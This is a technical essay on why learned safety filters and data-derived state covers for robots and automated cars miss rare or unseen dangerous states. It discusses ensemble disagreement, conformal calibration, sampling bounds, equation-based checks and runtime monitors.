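Safety labels can teach an encoder to keep information about a hazard only if the training data contain that hazard. Recordings of a working robot or car contain few failures, and some kinds of failure never appear in them. Many dangerous states therefore lie outside the set that the data shows, and learned models tend to process them like states in the data. In one simulation, a safety filter trained on data without failures did no better than guessing. The problem is less severe where engineers know the mechanics, because one or two extra dimensions may be enough to include the missing states.

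### Three kinds of rare state

Suppose an engineer has a year of recordings of an automated car taking the same bend on a dry road. Six numbers describe the car as a rigid body on a flat surface: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. While the tyres grip, the sideways speed measured at the rear axle stays close to zero, so the recorded states fill only five dimensions.

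Twice in the year, the car brakes almost as hard as its tyres allow. These states are rare, but they lie on the same five-dimensional set as the others, so all four premises of the argument against state explosion still hold. A grid over the set has cells for hard braking, but the transitions out of those cells may be wrong because a learned model has had only two examples to learn from.

If the car brakes slightly harder, it skids. The tyres, the road and the equations of motion are unchanged, but the rear axle now moves sideways, and no recording contains such a state. The premise that engineers can find the set of states that occur is therefore false if they rely on recordings, because they would estimate five dimensions when the reachable states fill six.

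A tyre may also burst, another car may hit this one, an attacker may tamper with the camera, or a software update may make the car take the bend twice as fast. Even an engineer who had found every state reachable under the old equations and policy could not assume that those states included the new ones. Changes like these defeat the premise that the set contains every state that matters for safety.

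### A model that predicts an escape

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of how a model can mispredict states missing from its training data. A simulated car moves at a constant speed, can only steer left, steer right or go straight, and has to avoid two regions. A world model learns the car's motion from pictures, but the training data don't include the car entering one of the regions. When the model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place.

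The jump matters because of how the safety filter works. It calculates a safety value V for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

Here ℓ(z) is negative if z is a known failure, z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. V is the lowest value of ℓ along the best path the car can take from z. If the predicted path jumps out of danger, V stays positive and the filter lets the car continue.

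Seo and colleagues attribute the jump to the way world models map unfamiliar inputs to familiar latent states. None of the training pictures shows the car inside the missing region, so training did not require the model to learn a latent state for it. The model instead predicts the latent state of a scene it did learn.

An encoder can make the same mistake before the model predicts anything. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. Given a picture of an unfamiliar maze, the model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from its training data. The encoder has then replaced a new scene with an old one, rather than merging two recorded scenes, and every later prediction starts from the wrong maze.

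Hansen and Wang argue that such errors are mainly due to gaps in the data. They used signs of the model's uncertainty to decide what to record next, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 trajectories. This is practical in a simulator, but recording 50 skids with a real car is harder, and someone first has to realise that the data lacks skids.

### Disagreement as a warning

After the jump, the predicted latent state looks normal, so a check on that state alone is likely to miss the problem. Seo and colleagues instead check the step that led to it. They train five or ten small networks, depending on the task, from different random weights to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere.

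Each network predicts a probability distribution, and their disagreement is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is the entropy, or spread, of a distribution. If the motion is noisy and ten networks all predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If they predict ten equally wide distributions that don't overlap, u is ln 10, or about 2.3. The measure thus separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary noise.

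When the filter calculates V, it treats any step with u above a threshold as a failure. One such step rules out a path, even if the model then predicts a jump to safety, because V is the worst value along the path.

For the simulated car, Seo and colleagues set the threshold using 500 drives kept out of training. With 95% probability, a new drive of the same kind has at most 5% of its steps above the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar drives, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps stay below the threshold, which could make a verdict of "safe" wrong.

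In the first test, all 1,000 training drives were safe, so every failure was unfamiliar. The filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version based only on the familiarity of the predicted latent state correctly classified 56% of the unsafe states.

In the second test, the car had to avoid a disc with a radius of half a metre. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives and a varying number of random drives, some of which hit the disc. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe states, so guessing scores 0.5.

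| Random drives added | Share of recorded states in the disc | Filter without disagreement | Filter with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Disagreement helps most when the data contain few failures, and adds nothing once there are enough of them. An average over all starting states hides the benefit. With 50 random drives, the filter kept the car safe in 98% of about 10,000 safe starting states without disagreement, and in 97% with it. In the 181 starting states where the car was heading for the disc, disagreement raised the figure from 63% to 82%.

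Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. Its training data included 90 failures, but a tower can fall in many other ways. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. It fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the disagreement filter. In a simulated task with a stack of three blocks, the ordinary filter reduced failures from 41% to 30%, and the disagreement filter reduced them to 20%, although 8% of attempts with the disagreement filter ran out of time.

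The researchers assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, so they don't claim to guarantee safety. The method can warn about a skid that isn't in the data, but they don't claim that it can handle a disturbance such as a burst tyre.

A verifier could use the threshold in a similar way, by treating every unfamiliar step as leading to an uncertified state. The proof would stay sound if the disagreement exceeded the threshold on every step where the model's prediction might be badly wrong. Nobody has proved that this condition holds for these networks, and two later experiments show that it can fail.

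### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement among networks can fall while a world model's prediction error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied world models of the Dreamer type, which Seo and colleagues also use, on four simulated tasks. They started the models in unfamiliar states and let them predict 50 steps without new observations. Disagreement among five networks started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, while the error in the predicted body positions increased.

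Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting towards well-recorded regions of the latent space, where the networks agree. They acknowledge that their plots of this drift are only qualitative evidence, but they did measure the separation between disagreement and error. A filter that needs only one warning per path can still work if the warning comes before the prediction drifts back into a well-recorded region.

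The same drift is a reason to be careful with automatic corrections. *MEND* (2026) describes a method that finds suspicious parts of a predicted latent state and moves them towards the set of valid states. This makes sense when the true next state is ordinary. But if the car is about to skid for the first time, the correction could replace a bad prediction of a skid with a convincing prediction of normal driving.

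Networks can also agree from the start if the scene looks familiar but the dynamics have changed. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement was the same inside the zone as outside it, because they had all learned the old speed and the images didn't show that it had changed. In the example run, the filter of Seo and colleagues let the car hit an obstacle. So did another filter that compares the safety value with later estimates from the same model, because both numbers were based on the wrong speed.

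Cao and Bansal's remedy is to compare each prediction with what happens next. At every step, their filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent distances determine a radius q. The filter then replaces V at the next predicted state ẑ by the lowest value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z within a distance q of ẑ

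When the car enters the slippery zone, the prediction error jumps, q grows, and the filter steers away earlier.

They tested the method on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs across four filters. When the camera images were ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next best filter. In a simulated task with shifts in the model's timing, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the robot's state as unfamiliar.

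The theorem behind the method limits how often the true latent state falls outside the search region. With the settings from the simulated task, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

with a probability of at least 95%, provided the run resembles the calibration data. For 100 steps, that allows 47% of them to fall outside. Even in a very long run it allows 30%, and those steps could include the ones just before a crash. Cao and Bansal say that their filter is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It can respond to a wrong prediction only after observing one, which is too late if the first wrong prediction concerns the collision itself.

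### Small directions that trigger extreme events

Reducing the dimension can remove a dangerous direction that is present in the data. PCA, for example, keeps the directions with the most variance. Suppose x varies with a standard deviation of 1 and has no effect on safety, while y has a standard deviation of 0.01 but grows tenfold every second. PCA can keep 99.99% of the variance by keeping x and dropping y, but two seconds later y varies as much as x.

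*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022) reports that reduced models often forecast badly for this reason, and that autoencoders also tend to cut sensitive directions with low variance. It proposes weighing a direction's variance against its influence on the future. In the example, a method that does this keeps y, because a small change in y has a hundred times as much effect after two seconds, whereas a change in x has no effect on safety.

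The Kolmogorov flow is a simulated two-dimensional fluid that researchers use as a simple model of turbulence. It usually dissipates energy at a fairly steady rate, with occasional bursts. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (2026) counts a burst as extreme if the dissipation rate is more than two standard deviations above its mean. In *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2017) traced the bursts to a spontaneous transfer of energy within one group of three interacting waves, not to the external force that drives the fluid.

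Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, reduced this flow with PCA and with a second method that also uses the gradient of future energy dissipation, which measures how much a small change in the present state would alter that dissipation. They then trained a classifier on each set of coordinates to predict bursts. At least eight PCA coordinates were needed to match the performance of two coordinates from the second method. A controller that acted only on those two coordinates eliminated the bursts in the run they show.

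A similar result came from a network of 101 simulated nerve cells that sometimes all fire together. Each cell has a fast variable and a slow one. The slow ones are about a tenth as large, so PCA largely leaves them out. The sensitivity-based coordinates include them and identify cell 23 as critical. With two of these coordinates, a classifier recognised 87% of the approaching events and 96% of the normal states.

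These results partly support the case for low dimension, because two numbers contain most of the information that warns of a dangerous state. However, selecting numbers by variance gives the wrong two. A sound abstraction built on the right two would also have to allow for everything they leave out.

The Kolmogorov flow also provides some evidence on whether extreme states lie on the usual set. In the two sensitivity-based coordinates, ordinary states form a ring and extreme states lie inside it. In the first two PCA coordinates, extreme states are scattered among the ordinary ones, so someone using that plot would conclude that they lie on the usual set. On a grid where the ring has a radius of ten cells, covering only the ring takes roughly 63 cells but misses the extreme states. Covering the whole disc takes about 314.

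An earlier paper, *Data-driven low-dimensional dynamic model of Kolmogorov flow* (2022), found something similar in a weakly turbulent version of the flow. After the researchers filtered out the bursts, two PCA directions contained most of the energy. A third direction captured the bursts. An engineer who had only quiet recordings could easily choose a two-dimensional model and miss the direction that captures the bursts.

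### Rarity is a separate problem from dimension

Even with the right coordinates, a learned model may have too few examples of danger. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity and consider it a major obstacle to safe automated driving. Their 2022 preprint contrasts it with the curse of dimensionality, in which data become sparse everywhere as the number of dimensions grows. When critical events are rare, there may be plenty of data, but almost none of it is informative about them.

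Liu and Feng's argument concerns neural network training, which repeatedly averages small corrections to the network's weights, one from each sample. Suppose one sample in a million is critical, meaning that it involves a crash or a near miss, and the corrections from ordinary driving cancel out on average. The ordinary samples still add noise to the average. They prove that if ordinary corrections are typically about as large as critical ones, replacing the ordinary ones with zero would reduce the variance of the average at least a millionfold. Without that replacement, training would need at least a million times as many samples for the same precision.

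The obvious solution is to train only on the critical samples, but someone has to identify them. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a recorded crash may also be uninformative, since the drive may have been ordinary until the last few seconds. Critical events are also scarce. Liu and Feng estimate that, at the safety level of human drivers, it takes about 100 million miles on average to record one fatal crash.

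A low intrinsic dimension doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a single number, the gap to the vehicle in front, describes everything relevant about a car. If the gap falls below two metres once in a million miles, a learned model will have very little data on what happens next, even though the set of states is one-dimensional.

An exhaustive check of known equations doesn't have this problem. It covers the cell for a two-metre gap as thoroughly as the cell for a fifty-metre gap, however often each occurs. The rarity of a state weakens a proof only where the proof depends on something learned from data, such as the arrows or the shape of the set.

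Low dimension does help with testing. Importance sampling, for example, simulates rare events more often than they occur and corrects the statistics afterwards. Liu and Feng cite a result that the method's variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests cover short scenes with few road users. The method could cover a longer scene if only a few variables matter in it and engineers know which ones.

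### What known mechanics still guarantee

A skidding car obeys the same laws of motion as a car with good grip, so the structural bound of six dimensions for a rigid body on a flat surface still holds during a skid, even though no recording contains one. Normal driving uses five of these dimensions, and skidding adds the sixth, sideways speed. With ten cells per axis, this raises the number of cells from 100,000 to a million. A computer can easily handle a million cells, so including the missing dangerous states takes very little computation in this case.

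Describing a car that rolls over takes twelve dimensions, because the car can also move vertically, pitch and roll. Processing a grid with ten cells per axis would take around four weeks at the speed of the 2014 program, which processed about 420,000 abstract states a second. That is a long time for such coarse cells, but feasible.

Experiments with fluids also suggest that equations are most valuable where data are scarce. *Data-assisted reduced-order modeling of extreme events in complex dynamical systems* (2018) compares a purely data-driven model of the Kolmogorov flow with one that also uses simplified equations. The two were about equally accurate near the usual states, but the model with equations was better during extreme events. *Predicting extreme events in a data-driven model of turbulent shear flow* (2023) studies a turbulence model with nine variables, and notes that its extreme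 events come from the same dynamical system as its normal behaviour. A grid over all nine variables would include the extreme events even if none had been recorded, but a grid of a billion cells would have only ten along each axis.

Some failures also begin close to normal operation. Blonigan, Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Are extreme dissipation events predictable in turbulent fluid flows?*, searched for what triggers bursts in a simulated channel flow with 65,536 grid points. They restricted the search to states near the average flow and to 50 PCA directions, which contain at least 90% of the flow's energy. There they found a state that leads to rapid growth in energy, and the flow's similarity to that state was a useful warning of later bursts.

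The region was in fact closer to the average than real states usually are. If ξᵢ is a state's coordinate along direction i and λᵢ is the variance in that direction, the search required

ξ₁²/λ₁ + … + ξ₅₀²/λ₅₀ ≤ 1

Each term averages 1 over the flow's states, so the sum averages 50. Real states may therefore resemble the trigger, but are unlikely to match it exactly. Blonigan and colleagues deliberately excluded triggers off the attractor because they wanted events that recur. Their success shows that some triggers lie near the usual set, but their search could not have found any far from it.

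Mechanics guarantees less when a tyre bursts. Six numbers still describe the car's motion, but the forces are different, so the old arrows may be wrong. An engineer can allow for this without adding cells by letting the friction at each wheel take any value from zero to its dry-road maximum at each step. The verifier then draws an arrow for every motion that some combination of these values permits. The same approach works for an attacker who controls the camera, if the verifier allows every steering command the car can carry out.

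The certified region is smaller as a result. If the proof has to allow for all four wheels losing their grip at once, when the controller can't influence the car, a cell gets a "yes" only if the car would slide clear of every obstacle. The engineer can certify more of the road by assuming that at least two wheels always grip, but the proof then doesn't cover a patch of ice wide enough for all four.

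## Can sampled states prove that a cover is complete?

No finite sample can prove that a cover's cells contain every state a system can reach. Samples can show that states outside the cells are rare, as long as the system keeps behaving as it did during sampling. Some theorems guarantee that samples can recover an entire set, but they assume that no part of the set is rare. A proof that a cover is complete therefore needs something besides samples, such as equations or exhaustive testing. A monitor that stops the system when it leaves the cover can sometimes replace that proof.

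### A branch that 100,000 samples miss

Suppose two warehouses have identical fleets of delivery robots. In the first, the robots only drive along the main corridors. The second also has a side passage behind a door that is almost always shut, and on average the robots spend one step in a million there. The states in the passage form an extra branch with probability p = 10⁻⁶.

An engineer draws N = 100,000 independent states from the second warehouse. Each one misses the branch with probability 1 − p, so the probability that they all miss it is

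(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

Yet a fleet that takes a million steps a day spends an average of one step a day in the passage. (If each visit lasts ten steps, that means one visit every ten days.)

A sample that misses the branch has the same distribution as a sample from the first warehouse, so no analysis can tell the two apart. Suppose a program declares a cover of the main corridors complete for 95% of samples from the first warehouse, where the cover is in fact complete. It will then wrongly declare the cover complete for the second warehouse with a probability of at least 0.905 × 0.95, or about 86%. A larger sample would reveal this branch, but for any sample size, a branch could be rare enough to be missed.

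### What a clean sample rules out

If none of N independent samples lands in a branch, its probability p is probably small. We can find an upper bound by asking how large p could be before a clean sample becomes surprising. The probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when

p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

Zero sightings in N samples therefore give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N. If p were larger, the chance of seeing none in N samples would be below 5%. For 100,000 samples the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the fleet could still be taking up to 30 steps a day in the passage. Lowering that limit to one step a day takes three million samples, and no finite number of samples can lower it to zero.

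The same rule gives an upper bound on the total probability of the states outside a cover, provided the engineer fixes the cover before drawing the N samples. If the engineer builds the cells around the samples, every sample lies inside the cover, however incomplete it is. The samples also have to be independent. A robot that saves its state ten times a second records 36,000 states in an hour, but if it spent that hour in one corridor, they count as far fewer than 36,000 independent samples.

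Statisticians can also estimate what a sample has missed without setting data aside. They divide the states into cells and estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next state falls in a cell with no samples. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of samples that are alone in their cells. If 40 of 100,000 samples are alone, the estimate is 0.04%. This works because any sample could equally well have been drawn last, and it would then have landed in an empty cell exactly when it is alone in its cell.

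On average the estimate is almost exactly right. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator has a small percentage error for every distribution, even with very large samples. The proof uses pairs of distributions that sometimes produce identical samples, although one has 1.4 times the missing mass of the other. Any estimate from such a sample is wrong by at least a sixth for one of the two. The proof guarantees an error this large only with a probability of about one in ten thousand, so it doesn't show that the estimates are usually bad.

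The absolute error can be bounded, but an estimate accurate to within 0.1% can't rule out a branch with a probability of 0.0001%. In the second warehouse, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero if every corridor cell has at least two samples and the passage has none.

### Theorems that recover a whole set

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, show how many samples are enough to recover a manifold's topology, such as its number of pieces and holes. They start with a d-dimensional manifold of finite volume V and draw n independent samples evenly from it. They then put a ball of radius ε around each sample. The balls together contain the whole manifold and have the same topology, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

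n > β₁(ln β₂ + ln(1/δ))

where

β₁ = V / [cosᵈ(θ₁) × vol(ε/4)], with θ₁ = arcsin(ε/8τ)

β₂ = V / [cosᵈ(θ₂) × vol(ε/8)], with θ₂ = arcsin(ε/16τ)

Here vol(r) is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r, and ε must be less than τ/2. The number τ is the manifold's reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point of the circle. Adler, Krishnan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Convergence of the reach for a sequence of Gaussian-embedded manifolds* that the reach of two separate spheres is the smallest of the two radii and half the gap between the spheres. A small reach therefore means the set bends sharply or two parts nearly touch.

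The proof divides the manifold into l small overlapping patches, each with a probability of at least α. It bounds the chance of missing any of them in the same way as the theorem of Lew and colleagues on sampled hulls. That chance is at most l(1 − α)ⁿ, which is no more than δ if

n ≥ (1/α)(ln l + ln(1/δ))

The quantities β₁ and β₂ are upper bounds on 1/α and l. For a single patch and δ = 5%, the formula reduces to α = 3/n, which is the rule for zero sightings.

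For example, suppose a robot patrols two circular tracks, each of radius 1 and at least 2 apart. The total length V is 4π and the reach is 1. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 5%, the formula requires 493 samples if the robot spends its time evenly over both tracks.

Balakrishnan, Rinaldo and colleagues (2011), in *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference*, assume only that the sampling density is at least a everywhere, instead of assuming even sampling. With a expressed as a share of the even density, each patch's guaranteed probability is multiplied by a, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/a. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth, up to logarithmic factors. If the robot is on the second track for only one step in a million, a is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the requirement rises from 493 samples to about 246 million.

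An engineer needs fewer samples if they assume a larger a. With a = 0.1, about 4,900 are enough. But this assumes that the robot spends at least 5% of its time on each track, which rules out a rare branch, and the engineer was sampling to find out whether there was one.

The formula also requires the dimension, the volume and the reach. Adler and colleagues point out that in practice the manifold is unknown, so little is known about its reach. Where a passage forks off a corridor, the reach is zero, because there are points equally close to both arms that lie as near the junction as we like. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) proves that without a positive lower limit on the reach, no method can reliably estimate the density at a point, even from unlimited data.

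Other theorems bound how far an estimated manifold can be from the true one. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, measure this with the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. A verifier needs a worst-case distance of this kind. They show that the average error of the best method shrinks roughly like

n^(−2/(2+d))

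so halving the error takes four times as many samples in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 18. The method that achieves this rate is impractical and uses the true dimension d. Their simple alternative doesn't need to know d, but its error bound depends on the number of recorded variables. With 26 variables, halving that bound takes about 67 million times as many samples. Both results assume a minimum reach and even sampling, although Genovese and colleagues say that any smooth density bounded away from zero would give similar rates.

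In later research on noisy data, Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the density is positive everywhere. The algorithm in their paper, *Fitting a manifold of large reach to noisy data* (2019), needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* does not assume a minimum density, but its test checks only whether some manifold lies within a small mean squared distance ε of the data. A branch half a unit away with probability 10⁻⁶ adds only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to that mean, so a manifold that omits it can still pass. The number of samples required includes a factor of 1/ε², so a test strict enough to detect this branch would need well over a trillion samples.

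### Limits on finding the dimension

Earlier sections described how dimension estimators go wrong in practice. Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, study how often even the best possible estimator is wrong in the worst case. For data without noise, they prove that this error probability eventually falls faster than exponentially as the sample grows. But for m recorded variables and a reach τ below 1, their upper bound contains the product

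τ^(−m(m−1)n) × n^(−n/(m−1))

With 26 variables, a reach of one half, and the bound's other constant set to 1, this product is above 1 until n exceeds about 10⁴⁸⁹¹. The true error probability may be far lower, but the theorem gives no useful assurance for any sample an engineer could collect.

The theorem sets a maximum sampling density, which prevents samples from concentrating on a lower-dimensional set, but it sets no minimum. Balakrishnan and colleagues note a similar difference between estimating a manifold's dimension and recovering its topology. One patch is enough to determine a manifold's dimension, because every patch has the same dimension. If a robot's states are two-dimensional in an empty room and six-dimensional when two people enter it, they don't form a manifold of this kind, and the theorem doesn't apply.

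In *On consistent estimation of dimension values*, Cholaquidis, Cuevas and Pateiro-Lopez (2024) prove that several estimators converge to the true dimension as the sample grows without limit, but this doesn't bound the error for any particular sample. In their experiments with one of these estimators, they calculate a dimension at each sample point and report the 90th percentile to guard against outliers. This could miss a higher-dimensional branch that contains less than a tenth of the samples.

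### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee from samples without assuming anything about dimension, reach or minimum density. An engineer could use it to choose the size of the balls in a cover:

1. Split a set of independent states into a training part and a calibration part with n states.
2. Score each calibration state by its distance to the nearest training state.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
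4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and let the radius r be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
5. Put a ball of radius r around every training state.

With 99 calibration states and α = 5%, k is 95. If a new state comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the new state lies inside the cover.

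The exact guarantee is

P(new state lies in the cover) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability is over the random draw of the calibration states and the new state together. The argument requires these states to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. As Mootz, Amani and Akhavian stress, this isn't a guarantee for each fixed calibration set. With 99 calibration states, the share of new states in the cover varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

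The guarantee also applies to new states overall, not to each kind separately. If robots spend 4% of their time in a loading bay, a cover can meet the 95% target without including any states from the bay.

Guaranteeing a lower miss rate requires more data. Since k can't exceed n, the calibration set needs at least 1/α − 1 states, which is 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. A sample of 100,000 can guarantee an average miss rate of about one in 100,000, so the cover could still miss the side passage.

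Successive steps of one drive aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Seo and colleagues therefore give each drive a single score, the level of disagreement that at most 5% of its steps exceed. With 500 calibration drives, the threshold is the 476th smallest score. Scoring each drive by its highest disagreement would account for every step, but it would also raise the threshold, so more unfamiliar steps would fall below it.

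### When the new states come from somewhere else

The guarantee can fail once the new states come from a different distribution. A retrained policy may take another route. Someone may start leaving the warehouse door open, so a third of deliveries go through a passage where the robots used to spend one step in a million. Even installing a safety filter changes the distribution, because the robots brake in places where they used to keep driving.

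If the distribution of states changes but no event's probability changes by more than t, the probability that a new state lies in the cover falls by at most t. If t is 10%, a 95% guarantee therefore becomes an 85% guarantee. But an adversary who can choose the robot's state can put it outside the cover every time, whether that state's previous probability was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

A threshold set on familiar data, like the one in the filter of Seo and colleagues, limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Suppose we replaced the networks' disagreement with a random number between 0 and 1. After calibration, about 95% of familiar steps would fall below the threshold, as the conformal guarantee requires, but so would about 95% of hazards. In their experiments, Seo and colleagues found that the real measure did far better than this, but the guarantee does not ensure that result. They acknowledge that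 it covers only familiar data, and that the model's prediction may be wrong even for a step that the filter classifies as familiar.

Calibrating on hazards does limit misses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian set their filter's threshold using n hazards, which are unsafe actions that they kept out of training. If a higher score means more danger and the acceptable miss rate is δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the hazards' scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 499 hazards and δ = 2%, that is the tenth smallest. A new hazard scores below it with a probability of at most 2% if it is exchangeable with the 499. If all 499 were collisions with walls, the guarantee doesn't extend to a collision with, for example, a forklift.

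### What can replace a complete sample

A probabilistic guarantee may be enough if the possible damage is limited. Suppose the worst a robot can do outside the verified cells is scrape a shelf, at a cost of $200. If three million independent test states all lie inside the cells, then with 95% confidence the fleet spends at most about one step a day outside them. The expected damage is then at most about $200 a day, which a company could budget for. If the same step could kill someone, one a day would be unacceptable. In both cases the engineer has to keep checking that the warehouse and the policy haven't changed.

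Exhaustive testing can give a proof without any probabilities if the engineer knows how quickly safety can vary between test points. Let h(x) be the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle after its next step from state x, and let K be a known Lipschitz constant, so that moving x by one unit changes h by at most K. The engineer chooses test points so that every possible state is within r of one of them. If h is greater than Kr at every test point, then for any state x and the nearest test point xᵢ,

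h(x) ≥ h(xᵢ) − Kr > 0

so no state leads to a collision on the next step. A rare state can't escape this argument, because the engineer places the test points wherever they are needed instead of waiting for the system to visit them.

The number of test points needed depends on the ambient dimension. In a box with sides 10 units long, putting a test point within half a unit of every state takes 225 points on a square grid in two dimensions, and about 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ on the corresponding grid in 26 dimensions. Testing only a two-dimensional set inside the box would take far fewer points, but the engineer would first have to know that no state lies outside that set. Estimating K from samples isn't enough either, since the estimate can be far too low near a jump.

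Equations can provide the set when samples can't. An engineer can use recordings to guess which cells the system visits, then use the equations of motion to check that every possible move from those cells ends in one of them. If the check passes and the starting states are also in these cells, no trajectory leaves them. In the second warehouse, the check would fail at the door even if no robot had ever gone through it, as long as the equations allow the door to open. Where physical laws cause the low dimension, the same laws can define the set, but nobody has such equations for everything a camera might see.

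A runtime monitor removes the need to prove that the cover is complete. At every step it checks whether the current state lies in the verified set, and if it doesn't, a backup policy such as braking takes over. The check takes little compute because the monitor looks up only one cell at a time. For the laser-guided robot, the verified set could pair each position on the floor with the 24 range readings that the floor plan predicts there. If a person walks in and blocks a beam, one reading no longer matches the plan and the robot stops.

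But the monitor has to detect the person in time. The 24 beams are 15 degrees apart, so beyond about 1.9 metres, someone half a metre wide can stand between two of them without blocking either. A robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so it could hit the person even if the monitor reacted instantly. At 1 metre per second, it needs only half a metre. A monitor that checks only latent states may miss the person at any distance, since an encoder can map an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state.

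The backup also needs a safe place to end up. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian call a state recoverable if the backup policy can run from it for a fixed number of steps without a failure and finish in a terminal set. This set must contain no failures, and the backup must never leave it. One step of the backup from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, because the rest of the path is safe and can continue inside the terminal set. A robot in an empty warehouse can use standing still as its terminal set, but standing still isn't safe in a passage with forklifts, and an aircraft that has just taken off can't stop.
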